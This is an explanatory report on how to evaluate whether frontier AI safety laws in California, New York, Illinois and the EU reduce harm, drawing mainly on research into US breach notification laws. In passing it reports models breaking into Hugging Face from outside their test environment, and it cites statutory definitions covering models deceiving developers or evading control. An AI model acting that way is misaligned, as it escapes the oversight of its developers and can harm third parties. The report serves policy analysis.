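# How to Tell Whether AI Safety Regulation Reduces Harm

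## What it means for a law to reduce harm, and which laws are in question

AI safety regulation is law meant to lower the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) systems injure people, damage property or escape the control of the companies that build them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such laws since 2024, and some of their duties already apply. Whether these laws make anyone safer is an empirical question, and economists and legal scholars have long studied the same question about other laws. The closest earlier case is the breach notification law, which requires an organisation to tell affected people, and sometimes officials, when their personal data is lost or stolen. American states began adopting such laws in 2003, and researchers have studied them ever since, with conflicting results.

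### What happened, and what would have happened

A law reduces harm if less harm occurs than would have occurred without it. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people or firms without the law. Nobody can observe it directly, because a state in a given year either has the law or lacks it.

A law can work while the harm it targets grows, so long as the harm would have grown faster without it. The legal scholar Aniket Kesari notes in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that critics often doubt breach notification laws because data breaches keep happening. Breaches have continued, and reported identity theft rose as the laws spread, but there might have been more of both without the laws. Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to a law passed the year before.

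Kesari illustrates the problem with Colorado, which adopted a breach notification law, and New Mexico, which had none at the time. The outcome used to judge the law is the number of identity theft reports per 100,000 residents, counted from complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, and to its partners. Colorado's rate went from 92.5 in 2006 to 89 in 2007, so a simple before-and-after comparison gives a fall of 3.5. That figure combines any effect of the law with the effects of everything else that changed in those twelve months, such as which scams were common, how well banks caught fraud and how readily victims complained.

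New Mexico had no new law during the same twelve months, and its rate rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado's rate had also risen by 4.5 without its law, it would have reached 97. It was actually 89, so the estimated effect is 8 fewer reports per 100,000, more than twice the fall in the before-and-after comparison.

| Reports per 100,000 | 2006 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (law) | 92.5 | 89 | −3.5 |
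| New Mexico (no law) | 83 | 87.5 | +4.5 |
| Colorado minus New Mexico | 9.5 | 1.5 | −8 |

New Mexico is the comparison group, a set of places or firms not under the law that researchers use to estimate the counterfactual. The difference-in-differences is the change in the outcome under the law minus the change over the same period in the comparison group. Kesari uses these four numbers to teach the arithmetic, so 8 is not an estimate of the effect of breach notification laws in general.

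This estimate assumes that, without the law, reports in Colorado would have changed by the same 4.5 as in New Mexico. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. The levels may differ, as they did by 9.5 reports in 2006. No one can test the assumption directly, because no one can observe Colorado in 2007 without its law. Researchers instead check whether reports in the two states followed similar trends in earlier years, before either had a law. Kesari plots Colorado and New Mexico as a pair that passes this check, and Arizona and South Dakota as a pair for which the assumption is less plausible. Passing is only circumstantial evidence. A new fraud ring that set up in one state in the same year as the law would distort the comparison even if the earlier trends matched.

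"The same amount" could also mean the same percentage rather than the same number of reports. New Mexico's rise of 4.5 on a base of 83 is 5.4 percent. If Colorado had risen by that percentage, it would have reached 97.5, and the estimate would be 8.5. The two estimates are close because the states started at similar levels. For states that start far apart, the choice can change the conclusion.

The law must also not affect the comparison group. A national firm that encrypts its records to comply with one state's law will probably encrypt everyone's, and Kesari lists other ways a law can affect other states, including lawsuits that span several of them. Effects on places or firms that a law does not cover are called spillovers. If Colorado's law had also made New Mexicans safer, New Mexico's rate would have risen less than it would have without the law, and the estimate of 8 would be too small.

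Some of the difference of 8 may be due to chance, because state rates vary from year to year. The standard error is how far chance alone would typically move the estimate from the true effect if researchers repeated the same study many times. Researchers use it to construct a 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. About 95 in 100 intervals from such repeated studies would contain the true effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard error on Colorado's estimate were 3. The interval would run from about 2 to 14 fewer reports, and chance would be a poor explanation for the whole difference. If the standard error were 5, the interval would run from about 18 fewer reports to 2 more, and the data would be consistent with the law having no effect.

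Two states and two years cannot supply a real standard error, because they do not show how far two states' rates drift apart when neither changes its law. Estimating that drift requires data from many states over many years. The confidence interval also accounts only for chance, so if the parallel-trends assumption is false, more data will narrow the interval around the wrong number.

### What breach notification laws require

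In 2003 California became the first state with a breach notification law, and by 2018 all fifty states had one. The original California statute required a business to tell residents when an unauthorised person had acquired their unencrypted personal information, or when the business reasonably believed this had happened. Notice was due in "the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", rather than within a set number of days.

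Kesari finds that nearly all the state laws define personal information, list the organisations they cover, specify what triggers notice and set some rule about timing. Beyond that they differ a good deal. Most let a firm stay silent if it concludes that the breach is unlikely to hurt anyone. Some require notice to the state's attorney general or to credit reporting agencies as well as to the people affected, and some let individuals sue.

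States also keep amending their breach notification laws. *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), by the consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, surveys the laws of the fifty states and the District of Columbia as of 1 January 2026. It counts 20 states with a deadline of between 30 and 60 days, and 36 jurisdictions that require notice to the attorney general or another state agency. Only 21 make the notices available through a public search page. California replaced its loose wording with a 30-day limit in 2025. Of the California notices from 2020 to 2025 for which the group had both dates needed to check, only about 10 percent would have met that limit. So "had a breach notification law" can refer to quite different rules, depending on the state and the year.

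Legislators intended breach notices to have two effects. A person who receives a notice can limit the damage by freezing their credit or watching their accounts, and a firm that wants to avoid sending one has a reason to spend more on security beforehand. Notification laws leave the choice of safeguards to the firm, whereas a security mandate requires specific ones, such as encryption or audits, whether or not an incident has occurred.

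### The AI safety laws and their dates

AI laws cover too many subjects to be judged by a single outcome. According to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to biased decision-making software. Three American states have narrower laws aimed at catastrophic harm from the most capable models. These laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train such models and meet a law's size or computing threshold.

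California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, and that it took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. The law applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risk from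 models they use internally, by default every three months.

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades its developer's or user's control. A reportable incident can be much smaller. One injury is enough if it results from loss of control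 of a model or from theft of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does). No injury is required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same plan. An amended version became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026), and the codified statute, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sources from before the amendment may give a different harm threshold. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026), one such briefing, puts it at 100 deaths. The amended text in the New York State Senate's bill matches California's threshold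 of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's reporting deadline is tighter than California's, at 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but in stages. The 72-hour incident reporting requirement starts then, as does large developers' duty to file a statement of their ownership and contacts. The duty to publish a framework and the law's main new requirement, a yearly audit by an independent third party, start only on 1 January 2028. Under the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially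 complied with the law's framework and transparency duties, and assesses its internal controls. Because the audit checks compliance, a developer could pass it with a weak framework that it followed fully.

The EU's AI Act is older and much broader. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties only a year later, according to 高 (2026), in Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) adds that providers of the most advanced models must also address risks involving cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and fundamental rights. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to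 the market and impose fines, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The European threshold for a reportable incident is far lower than the American figure for catastrophe. Miller and colleagues write that an incident is reportable if it involves a death, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

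| Law | Start date | Incident reports | Independent audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework from 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
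| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, by type of incident | Not defined | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |

Courts or legislatures could still change the upcoming dates, and SB 53's own terms state that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

It is already hard to tell what companies would have done without these laws. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made publishing a framework an industry practice, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law had any effect. The law adds only what the company would otherwise have left out or later dropped, which could be almost nothing even with full compliance.

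### How far the precedent carries

Breach notification laws are the closest precedent for AI safety laws, mainly because both work through disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Newsom's request, recommended public transparency and a system for reporting adverse events, and the legislature endorsed the report's principles in SB 53's findings. Under SB 53 the developer writes its own safety framework, much as a firm under a breach law chooses its own security. Both kinds of law also require companies to report when something has gone wrong. Both started in California and spread as other states copied them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to adopt the same core template. Breach laws took fifteen years to reach every state, and the uneven dates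 gave researchers pairs of states to compare, such as Colorado and New Mexico.

AI incident reports are less like breach notices in who receives them. A breach notice goes to the person at risk, who can act on it, while an AI incident report goes to officials in confidence. The American laws exempt these reports from public records requests, and the states will release only anonymised summaries, beginning in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Half of the reasoning behind breach laws is that people who are warned can protect themselves, and this has no real counterpart in the AI laws. The remaining hope is that developers will take more care because they must publish their plans and answer to an official.

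A bigger difficulty is the small number of companies that the state AI laws cover. Breach laws bind thousands of firms, and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse has collected more than 85,000 breach notifications since 2005. Only a handful of companies meet both the computing and the revenue thresholds of the state AI laws; Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI. A change that one company makes for its own reasons can therefore look like the effect of a law. It is also hard to find a comparison group that the laws don't affect. The FTC can count identity theft by where the victim lives, but a developer generally releases the same model in Denver and in Santa Fe, and New York's act reaches any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state.

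The hardest part is that the most serious harms are rare. The FTC logged about 1.43 million identity theft reports in 2021, enough for a modest percentage change to show up in the data. But several years without an AI incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people would be unsurprising with or without a law. Less serious incidents do occur. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from outside their test environment, and a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Yet under California's definition, a break-in that injures no one and falls short of catastrophic damage is reportable only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. California's first summary could therefore show no incidents in a year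 when several such break-ins took place.

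## Tracing how a law is supposed to work and choosing what to measure

An evaluator who only counts rare disasters could wait many years to learn anything about an AI safety law, so it makes sense to look at what happens before them. A law prevents injuries indirectly, by getting a company to do something that changes a product or a practice. That change then has to affect someone who would otherwise have been harmed. The evaluator's first task is to write down every step from the rule to the harm and pick a measure for each. A measured step between the law and the harm is called an intermediate outcome. For a breach notification law, one example is how up to date a firm's software is.

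### The two channels of a breach notification law

In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti separate the two effects that legislators wanted from breach notices. For notices to work through consumers, recipients have to read the letter and act in time to stop the thief. An evaluator could measure the share of recipients who act, the number of credit freezes and the loss per victim. For notices to work through firms, managers have to fear the lost customers, lawsuits and mailing costs that follow a publicised breach enough to spend more on security, and that spending has to stop some attacks. An evaluator could measure sales after a breach, the quality of a firm's security and the number of successful attacks.

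Both channels reduce identity theft, but only the kind that starts with a firm's data. In a telephone survey for the FTC that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 12 percent of victims traced the theft to their dealings with a firm, and 56 percent did not know the cause. Firms were the source of 26.5 percent of the thefts with a known origin in a set of US Secret Service cases. The rest began with things like stolen wallets and mail, which a breach law does not address. For example, if a quarter of identity thefts started with firms and a law prevented a fifth of those, total identity theft would fall by only 5 percent.

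### Whether warned consumers protect themselves

For the FTC's *2006 Identity Theft Survey Report*, interviewers asked American adults, including those who had not been victims of identity theft, whether they had received notice of a breach since 2001. Of the 187 who said yes, 44 percent had done nothing and 55 percent had acted, most often by calling the sender or by closing an account or putting a password on it. Romanosky and colleagues cite this survey but describe the result slightly differently, writing that 44 percent of identity theft victims ignored breach notification letters.

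So most people who remembered a notice responded to it. The true response rate was probably lower, because someone who threw the letter away unopened is unlikely to remember it years later. The FTC also warned that some respondents may have counted a call from their card company about actual fraud as a breach notice.

The response was much lower after a breach at ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal information for background checks. Criminals posing as customers had obtained the records of 163,000 people, and the company offered those people free credit monitoring, credit reports and identity theft insurance. A ChoicePoint vice president said fewer than 10 percent of the people it notified called or asked for any of this, according to IT World Canada's *ChoicePoint data breach victims didn*. He suggested this was because people throw away mail from organisations they have never heard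 of.

In 2012 a hacker stole records covering about 81 percent of South Carolina's residents from the state's Department of Revenue, a tax agency that residents would have heard of. Mikhed and Vogan (2017), in *How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit*, compared residents' credit files with those of similar people in other states. They found that 29 percent of South Carolinians signed up for credit watches, and that the odds of freezing a credit file were 34 times those in the comparison group. Freezes had been very rare before, so the share of residents who froze their files may still have been small.

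It is less clear that the letters caused this. The state announced the breach on 26 October and offered free monitoring at once. About 693,000 people had signed up by 7 November, but the state only began mailing letters on 10 December. News coverage alone does not explain the response either. Mikhed and Vogan found that people in Georgia and North Carolina who received the same local television news, but whose records were not stolen, barely reacted. Residents seem to have acted because they thought their own data was at risk, and because the state had made acting free and easy.

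Even a consumer who acts on a warning is not fully protected. A credit freeze makes it hard for a thief to open a new account but does not stop the misuse of an existing one. Warnings may help mainly by shortening the fraud. Romanosky and colleagues cite an industry estimate that losses are 21 percent lower when victims detect the theft within a week. If that is the main benefit, the loss per victim could fall while the number of thefts stays the same, and an evaluator who counted only complaints would miss the benefit.

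### Whether firms improve their security

Security spending is hard to observe from outside a firm, but the age of the firm's web server software is often visible, and old versions often have security holes that newer ones have fixed. When a browser requests a page, the server usually sends back the name and version of its software. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, stores these details along with the pages. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) used them to work out how many months old each firm's software was.

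The full dataset covers 213,810 American companies from 2000 to 2018, but the estimate for California's 2002 law rests on about 14,000 to 15,000 of them. A national firm with Californian customers had to comply wherever it was based, so Murciano-Goroff kept only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, shops and nursing homes, and dropped those in states bordering California. The law was unlikely to affect the remaining firms outside California.

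Californian firms using Apache, then the most common web server, ran software 10 to 15 days (0.33 to 0.49 months) newer than they otherwise would have. The software's average age was about a year and a half, and Murciano-Goroff's abstract gives the effect as 1.8 to 2.8 percent. The range comes from different assumptions about firms that hide their version number. Firms using Microsoft's server showed no significant change, but that server reveals only its major version, so a firm could install every security update without any change in the data.

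Murciano-Goroff also concludes that large firms responded most, but the numbers behind this are inconsistent. They imply an effect of about 0.49 months for firms with up to 250 employees and about 1.5 months for larger ones. The effect for all firms combined should lie between these two figures, but the same data put it at 0.33 months.

This evidence supports a small effect on one security practice but does not establish why firms changed. The usual explanation is that they feared losing customers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether customers do leave after a breach. In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed a breach at Home Depot, the American home improvement chain, which later estimated that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers. The paper used one large bank's records of debit card purchases at 302 Home Depot stores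 over the 20 weeks around the disclosure.

The breach affected every Home Depot store, so the researchers had no unaffected stores to use as a comparison group. Instead, they compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main competitor, with 114 stores farther away. They reasoned that angry customers would leave only if they had somewhere else to go.

They found no difference in sales between the two groups after the disclosure. But the standard error was about 9 percent, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 16 percent to a rise of about 19 percent, which doesn't rule out a large loss. The estimate for the number of visits is more precise, and its interval excludes falls of more than about 5 percent. Neither measure would detect a loss that all the stores shared, for example if customers everywhere put off buying a new kitchen.

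Other studies have found that customers do react to breaches. Hydari and colleagues describe a study of a retailer whose breach affected only one sales channel. Customers spent less through that channel, but they moved to the retailer's other channel and the effect faded with time. Mikhed and Vogan cite research that found fewer patient visits at hospitals after breaches, and lower sales at Target after its 2013 breach. However, *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?* (2020) cites a survey in which only a minority of people said they would stop dealing with a breached company.

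Evidence from one retailer is too little to support Hydari and colleagues' suggestion that breach notification laws may be ineffective because the threat of losing customers is empty. Lost sales are only one of the costs of a breach. Romanosky and colleagues report that ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees, and that a breach cost the owner of the clothing chain TJ Maxx $178 million. Managers may also spend on security because they fear losing customers, whether or not customers would leave. That fear could fade as they watch other firms survive breaches. TJ Maxx's owner, for example, reported a 47 percent rise in quarterly profit a year after its breach.

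### The same exercise for a frontier AI law

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on a longer chain of steps. A frontier developer publishes a safety framework, and its staff then have to follow it when they test and release models. Following it has to lead to better safeguards, such as a model that refuses to help with a weapon or stronger protection against theft of its weights. Those safeguards should reduce the number of incidents, which should in turn reduce injuries.

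| Step | Candidate measure | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Number of commitments specific enough to check, such as a test result that would stop a release | Whether the company would have made them anyway, and whether it keeps them |
| Company practice | Audit findings; releases that the company changed or delayed after a safety test | Whether the tests were any good |
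| Model safeguards | Share of dangerous requests a model refuses in a standard test; hours that outside experts need to get past its safeguards | Dangers nobody wrote a test for; what users really ask |
| Incidents | Reports to officials, grouped by severity | Incidents that nobody noticed or reported |
| Injury | Deaths, injuries and financial losses traced to a model | Harm with no clear cause; disasters too rare to occur in the study period |

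The first row is the easiest to measure and probably the least informative, because the major developers were already publishing frameworks before the laws required them. Company practice is more informative, but outsiders can see little of it without an audit or access to the company's records.

Researchers have built hundreds of benchmarks, or standard tests for models, which provide plenty of data on model safeguards. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent test only for risks their designers had defined in advance, 79 percent rely on simple pass or fail rates, and only 36 distinguish harms by severity. On the others, a model could improve its score by refusing rude requests more often while remaining just as willing to help with something lethal.

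Yu and colleagues also warn that halving a model's score for toxic output may not halve the harm it does. One reason is that benchmarks don't account for how often people make each kind of request. If a model's failure rate on dangerous requests fell from 4 percent to 2 percent while such requests tripled from 1 million to 3 million a year, the model would give 60,000 dangerous answers a year instead of 40,000. Harm could rise even though the safeguards had improved. The law might well deserve credit for the improvement, since the old failure rate would have led to 120,000 dangerous answers.

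For the incident row, the problem is instead that a reporting law can change the number of reports without changing the number of incidents.

People who support the same law may also disagree about the last row. MichaelDickens (2026, *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*) asks how much such rules lower the risk of human extinction. An evaluator who counts injuries would not answer that question, even with perfect data. The sensible starting point is the harm the statute names.

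### Early measures and late ones

The early steps in a chain change sooner and are easier to measure, but changing them may not reduce harm. Murciano-Goroff's data allow a rough estimate of this trade-off because they cover two consecutive steps, from the law to newer software and from newer software to fewer hacks.

The second step comes from a separate comparison of about 172,600 firms between 2005 and 2018, of which 423 appeared in a public database as victims of hacking. Firms with older software were more likely to be among them. The estimated coefficient is 0.17 on the logarithm of software age, which means that doubling the age goes with about 12 percent higher odds of a hack in a given year. (Murciano-Goroff's text gives 18.5 percent for each extra month, but on a logarithmic scale that figure belongs to software about 2.7 times as old.)

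Together, the two steps imply that software 1.7 to 2.7 percent newer, the range in Murciano-Goroff's detailed results, would lower the odds of a hack by about 0.3 to 0.5 percent. That is at most about two of the 423 firms. No study of hacking records could detect so small a change, but the data on software age could be used to detect a change of ten days.

Even this small figure may be too high. Murciano-Goroff cautions that the link between old software and hacking is not a causal estimate. Firms that neglect updates probably neglect other things, such as passwords and staff training, and updating the server would not fix those. But a firm that updated its server in response to the law may also have improved its security in ways the data do not show, in which case the calculation would understate the law's benefit.

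An early measure is therefore only as useful as the evidence that the later steps follow from it. There is little such evidence for AI. If developers ran twice as many safety tests after a law passed, that would be good evidence that the law changed company practice, but weak evidence that it reduced injuries until someone showed that such tests lead to safer models.

Early measures are also easier for companies to game. Yu and colleagues note that fixed metrics encourage developers to aim for the score rather than for safety. If a regulator announced that it would judge the law by one benchmark, developers could train their models to do well on it, which would make the benchmark a worse indicator of everything else. An evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret and also measuring at least one later step.

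### Unwanted effects

The chains so far contain only the effects that legislators wanted. A law can also cause harm, and an evaluator who leaves this out will make the law look better than it is. Critics of breach notification laws, whose arguments Romanosky and colleagues summarise, say that people who get too many notices stop reading them, and that consumers waste effort freezing their credit after breaches that would never have hurt them. Unread notices would weaken the consumer channel, so the share of recipients who act is worth measuring every year rather than once.

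People may also take more risks when they feel safer. The economist Sam Peltzman claimed that seat belt laws did not reduce overall deaths because drivers became less careful. Hydari and colleagues question his data analysis and doubt that anything similar happens with data breaches, because the firm, not the consumer, controls the data. AI models are more like cars, since users decide how far to rely on them. If people check a model's answers less because they heard it passed an audit, some of the safety gain would disappear. Researchers could test this by measuring how often users catch errors planted in a model's answers.

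A rule for one company can also change what another company does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this could make a product less safe. In their model, one company makes a general-purpose AI model and a second adapts it for a use such as summarising doctors' notes. Each decides how much to invest in safety and in performance. The companies share the product's revenue, which increases if the product is safer or performs better.

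In the simplest example, the two companies split the revenue equally and each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. A company that adds *x* units of safety receives half of *x* and pays a cost of *x*², so its profit is highest when *x* is 0.25. Both companies add 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the second company to sell a product with safety of at least 0.45, a level the product already exceeds. The model maker can now spend nothing on safety, because the second company will have to supply the full 0.45. The model maker's revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.225, but it saves its cost of 0.0625, so its profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.225. The second company complies because it still makes a profit overall. The product ends up with safety of 0.45, less than it had without the rule.

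Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect in the example. If the minimum is below 0.375, the model maker earns more by carrying on as before, and a minimum somewhat above 0.5 makes the product safer. Rules for both companies can work better still. If the model maker must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than without regulation, because each can rely on the other to contribute.

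This result comes from a theoretical model in which Laufer and colleagues assumed the costs and revenues and treated safety as a single number that two companies can add to. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026) that the model "is not a measure of any existing law". The concern that a rule could lower safety also doesn't apply directly to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, because they regulate the AI model maker, and in the theory safety never falls when the model maker is the only company under a rule. The concern is greater for laws aimed mainly at businesses that use AI models. To find out whether such a law lowers safety in practice, an evaluator would have to track the safety work of both the model makers and the businesses the law covers, before and after it takes effect.

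Users may also switch to models that the law does not cover. Laufer writes that in June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. Within weeks, a Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released a model called Kimi K3, and it later made the weights public so outsiders can download and run it. The restriction was a national security measure rather than a safety law, but these events show that users who lose access to one model may soon have another, though they do not prove that anyone switched.

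Incident counts should include models the law doesn't cover, because users may switch to them. Suppose a law prevents ten incidents a year involving covered models, but four more occur with other models because users have moved to them. The law prevents six incidents on net, but an evaluator who looked only at the covered companies would report ten. Even a broader count may miss some incidents, because people who run a downloaded model on their own computers may leave no record of what they do with it.

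Finally, a law can delay benefits. If a developer holds back a model for three months of extra testing, hospitals and businesses that would have used it have to wait. The same delay would appear in the company practice row of the table as a sign that the law was working. To judge whether the delay was worthwhile, an evaluator needs to know what the extra testing found and what users could have done with the model in those three months.

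## Counting incidents when the law itself changes the count

Laws meant to prevent incidents often also require someone to report them. When such a law takes effect, recorded incidents can rise because companies report more of them, even if fewer happen. A change in the count that comes from more or less reporting, rather than from a change in what happened, is called a reporting effect. It can also lower the count and make the law appear to have worked, as when companies find a way around a reporting duty.

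Suppose 1,000 breaches happen in a state each year and firms disclose a tenth of them, so the public record contains 100. A breach notification law then leads firms to improve their security, and breaches fall by a fifth, to 800. The law also raises the share that firms disclose to 40 percent, so the number in the public record more than triples, to 320, even though fewer breaches happened.

### Breach counts

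Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti rejected breach counts as an outcome because the new laws forced firms to disclose many breaches that would otherwise not have entered the statistics, which gave the impression that breaches were increasing. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) describes a working paper by Nieuwesteeg that detected this reporting effect directly. Using records from 2005 to 2012, Nieuwesteeg found that the laws significantly raised the number of notifications, although firms still notified very rarely. Because of this effect, anyone who used notifications to measure harm would have to conclude that the laws cause breaches.

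Researchers often use the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's list of breaches. The Clearinghouse, a consumer group, compiles the list from state agencies, federal agencies, websites that track breaches, and the news, so its coverage of a given state depends on what that state publishes. Vaaler and Greenwood count 14 states that began publishing information about breaches between 2005 and 2019. California began in 2012, nine years after its law took effect. From then on, the Clearinghouse could find Californian breaches more easily, whether or not there were more of them.

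Vaaler and Greenwood try to guard against this in several ways. They adjust for yearly changes in the national total, which removes growth that all states share but not a jump in one state when it makes its files public. They also plan separate analyses that leave out breaches reported by state attorneys general or use only health care breaches, most of which come from federal records. The health care data are the least affected by changes in what states publish. But health care firms also have a federal duty to notify patients, so a state law probably changes their behaviour less than that of other firms.

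The total also depends on what one counts. The Clearinghouse's figure of more than 85,000 counts notifications, and one breach can produce notifications to several states. *Timing and Scale of U.S. Data Breaches*, by Jia, Pan and Shan, uses 19,255 incidents from the same source for 2005 to 2024. If a state added a duty to notify its attorney general, notifications could rise while the number of incidents stayed the same. Location is uncertain too. Vaaler and Greenwood warn that the list may assign every stolen record to the state where the company is based. The 2017 breach at the credit reporting company Equifax exposed the financial information of 147 million people, most of whom lived in other states.

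Reports also arrive late. Jia and colleagues find an average delay of 59 days and a median of 30, with breaches by insiders taking about 79 days longer to report than others. The most recent months therefore always look safer than they were. A law that shortens the delay also temporarily raises the count. Suppose 10 breaches happen every month and a new deadline cuts the delay from two months to half a month. In the year of the change, officials receive the usual 120 reports plus 15 that would otherwise have arrived the next year. The next year's count returns to 120, so an evaluator who compared those two years would find an 11 percent fall even though the number of breaches had not changed.

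### Complaints from victims

The FTC's identity theft complaints avoid some of these problems because they come from victims, whom the law does not bind. The FTC also collects them the same way in every state. The annual total rose from 154,327 in 2002 to 300,184 in 2008, then fell to 265,876 in 2009.

A theft appears in these figures, though, only if the victim discovers it, knows where to complain and takes the trouble to do it. A breach notice makes each of these more likely. A law may therefore increase complaints by making people more aware of identity theft, an effect Romanosky and colleagues call awareness bias. A nationwide rise in awareness does not matter much, because it affects states with and without the law alike. But if awareness rises more in the states that have just adopted a law, the law looks less effective than it is, and a study that finds no fall in complaints could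 be missing a real fall in thefts.

To adjust for awareness, Romanosky and colleagues searched two newspapers in each state for the phrase "identity theft" in every six-month period from 2002 to 2009. Their results held up. But newspaper coverage is an imperfect measure of awareness, since people can also learn about identity theft from a breach letter. The adjustment could also remove part of the law's benefit. If a law leads to more news coverage, and the coverage leads readers to freeze their credit, then comparing states with equal coverage leaves out the thefts those readers prevented.

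Surveys are a useful check because interviewers approach a sample of people whether or not they have complained to anyone. Romanosky and colleagues report that trends in the FTC's complaints were consistent with those in surveys by the Bureau of Justice Statistics and two private research firms, so the national trend is less likely to have come only from changes in reporting. But reporting could still have risen in Colorado and not in New Mexico, and an evaluation of state laws relies on differences between states.

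### Outcomes that are harder to distort

The most direct remedy is to use records kept by someone the law does not bind. A bank records a fraudulent charge whether or not the customer complains to the FTC, and a breach notification law gives it no reason to record charges differently. Romanosky and colleagues endorse a proposal to make banks release these records to researchers. But a bank often would not know whether the thief got the card number from a breach or a stolen wallet.

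Another remedy is to count only incidents too severe to hide. A death leads to a death certificate and often an investigation, so a new reporting law is unlikely to change the number of recorded deaths much. But this leaves a small sample, so chance could easily explain a drop from four deaths to two in a state after a law. The death certificate may also omit the cause being studied, such as advice from a chatbot.

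An evaluator can also track a similar harm that the law should not affect. If complaints about identity theft and fake prizes both rise by 10 percent after a breach law, people have probably become more willing to complain. If only identity theft complaints rise, that explanation is weaker. The comparison works only if people's reporting habits are similar for both harms and the law changes neither the second harm nor how people report it. For example, a breach letter that told people about the FTC's website might increase complaints of every kind.

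The FTC's fraud complaints, which cover things like prizes and internet auctions, were probably a poor measure of people's readiness to complain. They looked promising because the agency collects them in almost the same way as identity theft complaints. Romanosky and colleagues used fraud complaints as a proxy for causes of identity theft other than breaches. They found that more fraud complaints went with slightly fewer identity theft complaints, after allowing for differences between states and for national trends. If readiness to complain were the main influence on both, they should have risen and fallen together.

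### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

If two organisations independently compile lists of incidents, researchers can use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many incidents both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

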